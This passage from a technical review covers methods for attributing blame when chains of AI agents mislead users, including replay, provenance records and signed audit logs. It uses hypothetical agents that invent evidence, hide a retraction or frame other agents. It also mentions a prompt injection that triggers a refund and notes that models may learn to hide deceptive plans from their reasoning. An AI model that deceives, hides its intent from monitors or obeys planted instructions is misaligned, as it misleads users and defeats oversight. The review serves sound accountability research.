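Their own definition excludes the bodyguard's choice, because the assassin's act is enough to explain the death. It also requires that an agent have the same information in the imagined scenario when it takes the act in question. A careful summariser may be in the bodyguard's position if a deceptive relay reads its summary and then misleads the user about whatever the summary leaves open.

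Triantafyllou and colleagues also fix a problem that lets persistent wrongdoers receive less blame. Suppose a relay lies in its first reply and would have told the same lie in a follow-up message if its first reply had been honest. Preventing the false belief requires changing both messages, so the usual way of counting gives the relay a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A relay that would have lied only once gets a degree of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues do not count the additional changes to an agent's own behaviour, so both relays get a degree of 1.

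### Weights for chains of delegation

All these measures require an investigator to work out what would have happened otherwise. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes a much simpler calculation for chains in which each agent delegates work to the next. A delegation degree α between 0 and 1 states how much decision authority an agent receives. At 0 it only makes recommendations, and at 1 it acts without review. For k agents below the original delegator, the first version of the paper, from April 2026, defines the accountability weight of agent j as

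wⱼ = α₁α₂…αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁) for j < k

and the weight of the last agent as wₖ = α₁α₂…αₖ. The paper states that the weights always sum to 1. They do not. Write Aⱼ for the product α₁α₂…αⱼ. Then wⱼ = Aⱼ − Aⱼ₊₁ for every agent but the last, whose weight is Aₖ, and the sum is

(A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₃) + … + (Aₖ₋₁ − Aₖ) + Aₖ = A₁ = α₁

Every term except A₁ cancels, so the total is the first delegation degree, α₁. The published proof has 1 in place of A₁, which is correct only if α₁ = 1. With two agents, each with a delegation degree of 0.5, the weights are 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They add up to 0.5, which leaves half the accountability unassigned.

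The missing 1 − α₁ most naturally goes to the original delegator, who kept that much authority. In the example, the delegator would get 0.5 and the two agents 0.25 each. This fits Sun's formula and the definition of a delegation degree as the authority transferred to an agent. But the paper also describes αⱼ as the degree to which agent j delegates to the next agent. On that reading, the first agent kept 1 − α₁, so the remainder belongs to that agent, and the formula needs different indices. An operator would have to choose between these readings before an incident, since they can assign half of the accountability to different parties.

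After the first repair, Sun's limit on how much accountability one agent can bear applies only to the agents below the original delegator. Sun proves that no agent's weight can exceed 1 − (1 − ᾱ)ᵏ, where ᾱ is the largest delegation degree. If both degrees in a chain of two are 0.1, this limit is 0.19, but the original delegator's share is 0.9. For the agents below the delegator, α₁ is a simpler and tighter limit, because their weights are never negative and add up to α₁.

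Even with the correct total, the weights don't show who deceived the user, because they depend only on how much authority each agent received and not on what it knew or wrote. Suppose the relay in the drug example receives the user's question and delegates to the summariser, which delegates to the producer, and every delegation degree is 1. The producer then has a weight of 1 and the other two have 0. This may be acceptable in variant 1, where the producer invented the trial. But the weights are the same in variant 2, where everything the producer wrote was true, and in variant 3, where the relay hid the retraction.

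## Finding the responsible agent from logs and replays

Delegation weights are easy to compute because they don't depend on what the agents wrote. To find which message went wrong, an investigator has to start from a log of the run. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step that made a multi-agent task fail.

Methods for finding the responsible agent usually search for the decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the task succeed. In variant 1 this is the producer's invention. In variant 2 it is the summariser's cut, and the same is true in variant 3 if keeping the caveats would have made the user doubt the claim. In that case, a method that always found the decisive error would identify the careless summariser and not the relay that knew about the retraction. In variant 4, if the user doubts the claim only when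 two qualifications survive, no single correction would have been enough, so there is no decisive error.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat agents whose job is to catch mistakes differently. If a checker could still have corrected an error and should have done so, they attribute the failure to the checker's step. This rule would identify the relay in variant 3 if the operator had told it to look out for retractions. But it would also identify a careless checker in variant 1 instead of the producer that made up the trial.

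### Asking a language model to read the log

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have language models do it. The first benchmark for this task, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. It compares three procedures:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether it was the decisive error.
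- Halving: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, until one step is left.

The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Newer work has improved on both. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, ran the three procedures and a method of their own on the same 184 logs. With the language model GLM-5.2 as the judge, they found the following shares of correct answers:

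| Procedure | Agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

A model that reads the whole log at once usually gets close to the error but rarely identifies the exact step. A model that reads one step at a time must judge each step without seeing its consequences. A third method has the model repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contains the error. This takes only about five questions for a log of 29 steps, but the model cannot recover from choosing the wrong half.

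DeFA first works out which earlier results each step used. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before selecting one. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and a wrong count appeared at step 19. The table was correct, but the second agent had overlooked a film in it, so DeFA selected step 16.

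Stronger models also help, but not enough by themselves. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent commercial models directly which step caused the failure. The best scores for identifying the exact step were 52.4% on short logs, by GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on long logs, by Opus 4.8. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, in which case a single log would change the second score by almost four points.

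The same researchers found that small models contain more information about the error than appears in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the model named it in only 14.3% with the best prompt. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not.

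Scores for naming the agent are higher partly because there are fewer agents than steps. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the long logs in Who&When involve 5.7 agents on average. When GPT-4o was given each of these logs all at once, it named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong step. In the drug example, each agent writes one message, so the two scores would be the same. When an agent has written dozens of messages, an investigator should check which one the judge identified as the mistake before accepting that the agent was responsible.

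### Planted errors and natural ones

Human annotators can be wrong about what caused a failure. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by planting errors. Its software exactly replays the beginning of a successful run, inserts one mistake and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only runs in which the mistake turned success into failure. This process produced 12,326 failures with a known cause.

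Planted errors are much easier to find. DeFA identified the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text logs from this collection. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did better with a program that compares only the words and word fragments in each step, after learning from labelled failures which steps to rank first. The program found 90.9% of the planted errors, but 27.1% of the errors in logs from Chen and colleagues, in which the agents had failed without interference.

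A planted mistake may leave telltale wording that a program can learn to spot without understanding the task. But the two collections also differ in size and log length. The planted one had 6,257 labelled text logs of about six steps each, and the natural one had 218 logs of about 27 steps. An investigator with a real failure and few labelled examples should expect results closer to the lower figure.

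### When there is no single culprit

These scores all assume that each log has a correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three experts independently mark every step they thought had led to the failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%.

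The researchers attribute the disagreement to different ideas of what the agents should have done. Someone who expects agents to search the web first will object to an early step that looks harmless to someone who would have started by writing code. Variant 4 invites the same kind of dispute, even between experts who read the log correctly. An expert who thinks every report of a trial should mention its size will blame the producer, while one who cares most about the difference between "may" and "does" will blame the relay.

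The experts also disagreed partly because they could mark as many steps as they liked. The three annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), who labelled the critical error in each of 486 failed runs, agreed much more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the step was 0.91 for customer-service tasks and 0.67 for longer programming tasks.

But people can agree on the most important error and still leave out others that mattered. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) therefore looks for all the steps that were wrong given what came before, were not corrected later, and contributed to the failure. This fits variant 4 better, but the paper counts only hallucinations, wrong tool calls and unhandled tool errors as mistakes. The relay's "it does" might qualify, but the two omissions before it would not.

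In and colleagues recommend asking several models, preferably from different developers, and ranking steps by how many answers include them. On long logs, the best single model scored 0.44 for matching the experts' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and a random ranking scores 0.13. The best combination of three models scored 0.50. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at attribution than they are. That may be true, but a ranking earns credit for placing the right step anywhere near the top, so these results don't contradict models' low scores for naming the exact step.

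A vote also can't show that changing a step would have changed the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want investigators to run the agents again.

### Redrawing a step

Replay means rerunning a recorded chain from a chosen step, with that step changed or generated again. *Causal Agent Replay* keeps the earlier steps unchanged and has the agent repeat the chosen step with the same instructions and input. The later agents then respond to the new version. Because a model's output is partly random, the software repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original outcome.

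An investigator can rerun the agents in the drug example but not the user. The outcome to count is therefore whether the final reply states without qualification that the drug works. Suppose, with invented figures, that the producer in variant 1 makes up a trial in 20% of its attempts and otherwise reports that it found none. In variant 2, suppose that the producer is always accurate and the summariser drops the caveats in 30% of its attempts. The remaining agents always pass on what they receive. The shares of false replies would be:

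| Step redrawn | What stays as in the log | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Everything before its message | 20% | 30% |
| Summariser | The producer's message as well | 100% | 30% |
| Relay | The summary as well | 100% | 100% |

In variant 1, only redrawing the producer's message helps. Once the invented trial is in the chain, every rerun ends in a false reply.

In variant 2, redrawing the producer's message seems to help as much as redrawing the summary, although there was nothing wrong with the message. This is because the summariser then has to write a new summary, which usually keeps the caveats. Any early step can look important in this way because redrawing it also redraws the later step that mattered.

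*Causal Agent Replay* deals with this confound by choosing the last step at which redrawing has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. The paper calls this step the point of commitment. That step is the producer's message in variant 1 and the summary in variant 2. The rule also avoids blaming a step that only carries out an earlier decision. In the paper's example, a customer reply contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey and then issues the refund, and the software identifies the decision rather than the refund as the responsible step.

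The rule can still mislead when a later agent occasionally prevents a false reply. Suppose the relay in variant 2 adds a warning in 10% of its attempts. Redrawing the relay's step then lowers the share of false replies from 100% to 90%. After a thousand reruns the rule identifies the relay, but after only a few it may identify the summariser, because the drop may be indistinguishable from zero. The full series of results is more informative. The share of false replies is 27% after redrawing the producer's or the summariser's step and 90% after redrawing the relay's, so most of the chance of a true reply was lost at the summary.

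### Two steps that fail together

Sometimes a failure requires two mistakes, such as a producer that overstates the evidence and a checker that stays silent. *Causal Agent Replay* tests this kind of failure on a simulated run that ended badly only if two particular steps both went wrong. The software kept different combinations of steps as recorded, resampled the others, and divided the total effect among the steps by Shapley value. The two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received about 0. The shares added to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91.

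The paper gives the exact total as 1 − q², where q appears to be the probability that a redrawn step goes wrong. In that case q was 0.3. The bad outcome was certain with both steps as recorded and had a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 with both redrawn, a difference of 0.91. With only one step as recorded, the probability is 0.3. Each step therefore adds 0.21 if it is restored to its recorded version first and 0.70 if it is restored second, and its exact Shapley value is the average, 0.455.

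Testing the steps of the same run one at a time gives distorted results. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the probability of the bad outcome from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, much more than the total to be divided. Applying the rule about the last effective step would identify only the second step, although both were necessary for the failure.

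The simulation shows that the calculation works when the structure of the run is simple and known. The paper doesn't test it on real failures of language-model agents, where it could also require too many reruns.

### Substituting a better step

Redrawing cannot identify an agent that always makes the same mistake. If the summariser drops the caveats in every attempt, redrawing its step never helps. Redrawing any other step in variant 2 doesn't help either, so the method finds no cause. An investigator can get around this by replacing the summary with one that keeps the caveats and running the relay again.

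*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three corrected versions with as few changes as possible. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if at least one version would have led to success, and 0 otherwise. Redrawing therefore tests whether the agent might easily have done better, while substitution tests whether a better message would have helped, even if this agent would never have written it.

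Substitution can also flag too many steps. In variant 1, correcting any one of the producer's message, the summary or the relay's answer makes the reply true, so all three would score 1, as they do under the but-for test. A correction can also contain information that the agent did not have. The model that writes the corrections in CausalFlow receives feedback about the failure, so it may turn a relay's honest copy into a warning that the relay had no basis for.

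Bonagiri and colleagues used CausalFlow to repair 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. However, they reran the steps after the correction only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of these repairs. For the mathematics, web search and medical questions, a model predicted the outcome, so the other 354 repairs are less certain. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the method found the cause. On the programming tasks, a simpler method that had the agent revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures without identifying any particular step, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow.

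### Whether a replay matches the original run

A replay is evidence about the original run only if it starts from the same situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and let a fixed program, not a language model, continue from it. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

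The saved states had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. They conclude that developers should measure how often an unchanged replay matches the live run, not just compare replays with one another. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay* and CausalFlow.

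This experiment shows that identical copies can be wrong in the same way. The discrepancies did not affect the final result in any of the 24 states, so the experiment is not evidence that replays have led anyone to blame the wrong agent. Exact replay is often impossible with models that run on a vendor's servers, because their output can vary even at the least random setting. An investigator then needs to rerun the unchanged chain many times, as a control group for the reruns in which one step is changed.

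The restored situation must also include anything the agents changed outside their messages. In the AI Village, an agent created an empty file for a contact list that did not exist, and the file misled others. Correcting the first false message but leaving the file in place would make that message look less important than it was.

### What the log shows about knowledge

Replay can identify which message changed the outcome, but not whether the agent that sent it knew it was misleading. In variants 2 and 3, all three agents write the same messages, but the relay receives different information. A log that records only the messages the agents wrote cannot distinguish a relay that knew nothing from one that held a retraction notice.

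Chen and colleagues measured how much such inputs help. Their 220 logs include the instructions, messages and tool results that each agent had when it acted. A judge that could search the full log identified the right step in 30% of cases. This fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% when the general description of the system was also removed. Being able to rerun parts of the chain improved the full-log result by only three percentage points. The researchers also estimate that a developer could not reliably determine which agent was responsible for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records only outputs.

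An agent's inputs also show whether it introduced an error or inherited it. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) presents 1,140 failed runs and a method that compares each suspicious step with the instructions recorded before it. If the error was already in the instructions, the method searches earlier steps. In these runs, a median of 48 steps followed the original error, so the agent that displays a falsehood may come many steps after the one that produced it.

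Tool results are especially useful because the agent usually doesn't write them. But an agent can overlook them like any other input. The relay in variant 3 may have received the retraction notice among fifty pages of other material and not used it.

An agent's written reasoning seems to provide more direct evidence of responsibility. If a relay writes "the trial has been retracted, but I will leave that out", that is strong evidence against it. The absence of such an admission is much weaker evidence of innocence, and its strength depends on how the developer trained the model.

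If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to mislead someone, the model can avoid the penalty by misleading people less often or by leaving such plans out of its reasoning. A relay trained this way might hide a retraction without leaving a trace of the decision in its reasoning.

An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. An investigator thinks a relay is equally likely to have hidden the retraction on purpose or overlooked it, then finds nothing incriminating in its reasoning. If deceivers write nothing incriminating 10% of the time and innocent agents never write anything incriminating, the probability of deception falls from 50% to 9%. If the penalty has taught deceivers to write nothing incriminating 40% of the time, the probability falls only to 29%. The investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer ever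 penalised the model's reasoning, and can't learn this from the log of a single run.

In the *Trilemma* experiment, some agents argued themselves into believing a false claim, which shows that even an honest record of reasoning can be hard to interpret. A replay can provide evidence independent of what the agent wrote to itself. The investigator could remove the retraction notice from the relay's input and rerun its step many times. If the relay usually names the trial without the notice but not with it, it probably noticed the retraction and avoided drawing attention to it. If the replies are the same in both cases, the relay may have overlooked the notice, or it may have wanted to persuade the user either way. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator would have to change what the relay stood to gain.

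## Records of where a claim came from and who changed it

A log lists events in order, so an investigator has to trace a sentence in the reply back message by message. Developers can make this easier by attaching a provenance record to each claim, showing where it came from, what supports it and which agents have handled it. Later agents can then read the record before they pass the claim on.

### A record for the drug example

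*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested records with five fields: the claim and its support status, source, evidence and transmission history. The table shows what such a record could contain at each handoff in variant 2. The last row adds a field for whatever else was in the agent's context.

| Field | Producer to summariser | Summariser to relay | Relay to user |
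|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | One trial of 40 patients suggests the drug may shorten recovery, and nobody has replicated it | A trial shows the drug shortens recovery | The drug shortens recovery |
| Support status | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Source | The research report | The research report | The research report |
| Evidence | The passage with the result and the number of patients | The same passage | The same passage |
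| Transmission history | Producer wrote the claim | Summariser shortened it | Relay removed the mention of the trial |
| Material the agent received | The research report | The producer's message | The summariser's message |

The summariser has still changed "suggests" to "shows", but the relay now receives a strong claim marked as weakly supported and can detect the mismatch. The user benefits only if the operator displays the support status with the claim.

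In variant 1, the producer would have to either leave the source field blank for the trial it invented or name a report that contains no such trial. Any agent that can open the report could discover that the trial isn't there. In variant 4, the number of patients would remain in the evidence field after the producer cut it from the claim.

The last row matters most in variant 3, where it would list the retraction notice among the material the relay received. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that assigning responsibility requires records of both causal contribution and what each party knew or could reasonably have foreseen. They judge foreseeability by the standard of a well-informed party in the same role, so that nobody can escape responsibility by staying ignorant. They have people and companies in mind, but the same information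 distinguishes the relay in variant 3 from the one in variant 2.

Variant 3 also shows why agents should not always copy a record unchanged. The relay should change the support status from "weak" to "retracted" and add the notice as evidence. The developer therefore has to decide which agents may change the status and what they must provide as a reason.

### Five stages with and without records

Cao and Dou took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking collection that uses Wikipedia as its evidence. They chose claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Five agents in sequence each had to write a concise "verified summary" for the next, but none received anything to verify the claim with. In one condition, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other, each agent received a record with the five fields and had to return a record with the same fields.

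The agents ran on five small open-weight models. Each model handled all five stages in one set of runs, and a mixed chain used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, always in that order. The researchers then used another model to estimate whether each output implied the original claim and whether the claim implied the output. If both were true, the meaning was unchanged. If only the first was true, the agents had added something, and if only the second was true, they had lost something. These are the results after the fifth stage:

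| Compared with the original claim | Same model, text | Same model, records | Mixed models, text | Mixed models, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Information added | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Information lost | 3.9% | under 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Claim no longer recognisable | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |

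Not every change in the text-only chains was harmful, because an agent that corrected a false claim from its own knowledge would count as contradicting it. But the agents also made things up. In the mixed chain without records, the share of factual statements supported by neither the original claim nor any evidence rose from 6% after the first stage to 59% after the fifth.

The largest drop in the mixed chain came at the fourth stage, where Mistral wrote the messages and the share of claims that kept the same meaning fell from 79% to 42%. Because the models always ran in the same order, the experiment can't show whether Mistral is worse at preserving meaning than the others or received texts that were already hard to preserve.

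No agent verified any claim in either condition, so the records kept unsupported claims intact. Keeping them intact is useful if the reader can see that they are unsupported. Otherwise, the records only help doubtful claims reach the reader unchanged. The researchers also took each claim's support status from FEVER's labels. In a working chain, an agent would have to assign that status, and a producer that invents a trial could also mark it as solid evidence.

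Cao and Dou also did not test which part of the record helped. Agents with records could copy the claim into a separate field, while the others had to write a prose summary. In Zeng's experiment with job handovers, messages with fixed fields drifted least, although they contained no information about sources. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the format. A third group of agents, with a structured message but no provenance fields, would have shown how much of the improvement the format explains.

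To measure whether the records survived, the researchers checked each output for five things: a valid format containing a claim, and an unchanged support status, source, body of evidence and transmission history. In the mixed chain, 64.6% of Mistral's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 99.9% of Granite's at the next stage. Granite did not repair the damaged records, but it could still pass by copying them accurately, because the checks compared each output with the record the agent had received.

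Cao and Dou did not report what share of records passed every stage, but their figures put limits on it. In the mixed chain, the share must have been about 64%, because nearly all the failures occurred at one stage. In the single-model chains, between 84% and 94% of records passed each stage. About 60% would have passed all five stages if failures were independent, but the true share could be anywhere from 52% to 84%, depending on how often the same record failed more than once.

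### Tracing a claim through paraphrase

If the agents kept no records, an investigator has to work out which earlier text a sentence came from. Searching for matching words doesn't work well. "Patients who took this medicine got better sooner" means much the same as "the drug shortens recovery" but shares no words with it, while "the drug does not shorten recovery" uses nearly the same words but contradicts it.

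*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly word matching fails. It scored the similarity between sentences in language models' answers and the sources behind them, based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. The typical score was about 0.05, whereas plagiarism checkers look for about 0.5.

Their own method compares embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each sentence in an answer, it finds the best-matching stretch of words in every source, then selects the source with the closest match. It uses the similarity as a confidence score and attributes the remainder to the model's own knowledge. In their example session, the method attributed 72% of one sentence to the user's prompt and 28% to the model.

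The method that picks one stretch per source identified the right type of source for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on the model that wrote them. Comparing the answer with every sentence in the sources did so for only 41% to 57%. A web page with thousands of sentences usually contains one that resembles the answer by chance, while the user's question has only two or three sentences. These results come from answers to only ten questions, all in Chinese, and a language model helped to label the correct sources.

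Even a correct trace does not show that the source supports the claim. The claim "A trial shows the drug shortens recovery" closely resembles the producer's careful sentence, so a similarity-based method would probably link the two with high confidence without detecting that the caveats are missing.

Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of link. One text *derives* from another if an agent produced it by transforming the other. A text *supports* a claim if it gives grounds for believing the claim. An output *depends* on an input if the output would have been different without that input. In variant 2, the summary derives from the producer's message and depends on it, but the message does not support the summary.

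Links also differ in how they got into the record. Software can log some as they happen, such as which agent read which message. An agent may declare others, for instance by citing a source, but the source may not support what the agent wrote. Investigators have to infer the rest, such as whether the summariser's message changed the relay's reply.

*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes software that splits an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own, and retrieves possible evidence for each. The software then checks directly whether the evidence supports the claim, with stricter rules for numbers and units. It would split the producer's sentence in variant 2 into at least three claims: that a trial suggests the drug may help, that the trial had 40 patients, and that nobody has replicated it.

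In a test on a financial system with eight specialised agents, the software found support for 87.4% of 23,093 claims. It found support in Wikipedia for 69.6% of 3,082 claims in answers to general questions. Language models made these judgements, and the researchers did not calibrate them against human reviewers or compare the software with other methods.

The evidence for the financial agents' claims included the agents' own data and logs, which made matches easier to find, so the difference between the two rates does not show that these agents were more truthful. Using these records may also have allowed one agent's invention to count as support for another's claim. In variant 1, the relay's answer agrees with the producer's message, so a useful check would have to accept only evidence from outside the chain.

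Checking each claim in an answer also misses some omissions. If the producer in variant 4 leaves out the number of patients, every remaining statement in its message may be well supported. To notice the omission, a checker has to start from the source and check whether its important claims appear in the answer.

### Measuring how complete a record is

Before relying on a record, an investigator needs to know how much of the chain it covers. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures for this. For each action, they consider the chain of responsibility that leads from the agent that acted back to the person who made the request. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an investigator can recover this entire chain:

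AC = actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions

Attribution chain depth is the average length of the part that the investigator can recover:

ACD = total length of the recovered parts / all relevant actions

Suppose the user asks the relay, the relay delegates to the summariser, and the summariser delegates to the producer. The record links the relay's reply to the user, but for the summariser's and producer's actions it lists only the agent that acted.

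| Action | Full chain | Full length | Recovered length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer searches | Producer, summariser, relay, user | 4 | 1 |
| Summariser writes a summary | Summariser, relay, user | 3 | 1 |
| Relay replies | Relay, user | 2 | 2 |

Only one of the three chains is complete, so AC is 1/3. ACD is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.3, whereas a perfect record would give 3. The recovered part of a chain ends at the first gap, so if the record doesn't show who sent the producer to search, having the user's name elsewhere in the record doesn't help.

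These measures count names, and a record can list everyone's name without including what they wrote. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many actions appear in the record and how many of the necessary details survive for each. They prove that leaving out a single required field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if an operator requires the relay to search before forwarding a medical claim, but the log has no field for searches, nobody can tell from the log whether the relay complied.

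Even a detailed record is weak evidence if someone could have changed it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can edit entries unnoticed. At the second, the system accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. The third links entries with hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that change if the text changes. At the highest, each entry or batch also has a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can verify. Signing an old log does not help much, because someone may already have altered it.

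Strong protection against tampering is uncommon. Wang and colleagues compared observability and provenance systems and found none described as having a tamper-evident log. Delay does not seem to be the main obstacle. A tool that some of Nian's co-authors helped to develop checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed entry, which took a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But it reliably records only which agent made the call, not the chain of delegation behind it.

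### Signed messages that cite their inputs

The system that Du and Chen call Audita combines a signed record of the whole chain with their method for grading causes. Every message between agents has five parts:

- its author
- its content
- citations of the messages it acts on
- the effect that its author commits to bringing about
- a signature that covers the other four parts

In the drug example, the relay's reply would cite the summary, and the summary would cite the producer's message. At regular intervals, the software seals a batch of messages by computing one hash for all of them and linking it to the previous batch's hash. If the operator, the vendors and an insurer all hold copies of these hashes, none of them can rewrite the history without the others noticing. Agents also sign receipts for the messages they receive. Each signed message takes up 393 bytes.

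After an incident, the software sorts the record into messages that pass all checks, messages that fail one, and messages that are missing but have left a trace, such as a citation in a later message. It uses only the first group as evidence. It then discards any message whose promised effect did not happen or did not contribute to the outcome. Finally, it calculates a degree of responsibility for the remaining messages and tests each proposed cause by replay.

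The citations help with the relay that ignored the summary and invented its own claim. If it cites no summary, no path leads from the earlier messages to the user, and the software rules out both of their authors as causes of the false belief. But agents declare their own citations, so a relay could cite a summary it had ignored or rely on one without citing it. Replay can expose some false citations, but a missing citation may keep a real cause out of the analysis.

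The strongest results need three assumptions:

1. Investigators can rerun the system exactly.
2. Agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.
3. Nobody steals a signing key.

The first assumption requires fixed models and fixed random seeds. Replays must also run one at a time, because a server that handles several requests together can round numbers differently. Audita also reruns the chain unchanged and stops if the result differs from the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found this comparison with the original run missing in other replay methods.

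If exact reruns are impossible, the software runs the chain n times unchanged and n times with the suspected message removed. To keep the probability of reporting a false cause below α, it reports the message only if the share of bad outcomes falls by at least

δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

where δ is the smallest reduction that the operator considers important. With α = 0.05, the second term is about 0.30 for 100 reruns and 0.09 for 1,000. After 100 reruns of each kind, a message whose removal lowered the share of false replies by 25 percentage points would therefore still go unreported. This protects agents against false accusations but makes it easy to miss causes on a commercial model whose output varies.

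### Causes that did nothing wrong

Du and Chen test whether an agent was a conduit by replaying it with a clean input, because an agent that only copies should then produce a clean output. In their model of a delegation chain, one agent introduces an error and two others pass it on. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1, as in variant 1, but only the first has broken a duty. The software marks the other two as conduits.

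The conduit flag alone does not clear an agent of blame. The relay in variant 3 passes on the summary as faithfully as the one in variant 2 and would presumably get the same flag. The software could distinguish them only if the operator had registered a duty to disclose retractions and the record showed that the notice had reached the relay.

For this reason, Audita separates involvement, which means being a cause, from culpability, which also requires a broken duty. Each duty must depend only on the agent's own messages, failures to act and inputs, so another agent's accusation never counts as evidence of a breach.

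The separation protects agents that follow the rules from others that try to frame them, like the relay that lies only when it sees a particular producer's message. An agent can also frame another without contributing to the harm. Suppose a careless summariser exaggerates any report it receives, and two producers would normally both send accurate reports. The user would be misled even if the first producer stayed silent, so the first producer's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the second producer deliberately sends nothing, the user is misled only if the first producer sends its report, so the first producer's degree rises to 1. The second producer is not a cause of the false belief, because the user would also have been misled if it had sent its report.

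Du and Chen prove that no such scheme can make an agent culpable if its recorded conduct complied with its duties. They acknowledge that this follows from their definition. The result's practical value depends on which duties the operator registers.

They also prove that the software can identify the framers if the operator has registered in advance how each agent should normally behave. The software looks for the smallest set of departures from that behaviour that raised the innocent agent's responsibility, and grades the agents that made them in the same way as other causes. In the example, it would find that the second producer's silence raised the first producer's degree of responsibility from 1/2 to 1. Another theorem extends the protection against unfair blame to this search. In 330 simulated incidents that made a harmless departure look like the framing, the software always named the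 real attacker and never found the agent that made the harmless departure culpable.

### Forged and deleted messages

Du and Chen tested whether the signatures helped by adding forged messages to two versions of the same record, one with signatures and seals and one without. In the unsigned version, the forgeries caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 tests. In the signed version, they failed verification and did not change any result.

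Signatures cannot stop someone from deleting a message, but the sealed hashes and the citations show that it existed. When a message is missing, the software reports a range instead of a single degree of responsibility. Suppose two producers independently invent the same trial, so that each has a degree of 1/2, and someone deletes the second producer's message. The remaining records leave open the possibility that the first producer acted alone, so its range runs from 1/2 to 1. A deletion cannot raise the lower end of the range for an agent whose own messages are all intact.

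Du and Chen prove a matching result for guilty agents. Deleting evidence can lower the bottom of an agent's range but never pushes the top below the agent's original degree, so a guilty agent can create doubt but cannot clear itself. The software also names the author of each missing message. In 450 tests with deletions, the range always contained the correct value.

If no log survives, an investigator may still be able to work out from the final text which agent wrote each passage. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. With teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent names, its accuracy at identifying agents was only 22% to 24%, although other methods reached at most 4%. The signal cannot show what an agent had read.

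### Results with language-model agents

Du and Chen also used their teams of maths-solving agents to compare Audita with other methods. They injected faults to produce failures and measured errors as they had for the robot accidents. The table gives the average error with Qwen2.5-72B.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one message at a time | 0.408 |
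| Shapley value | 0.223 |
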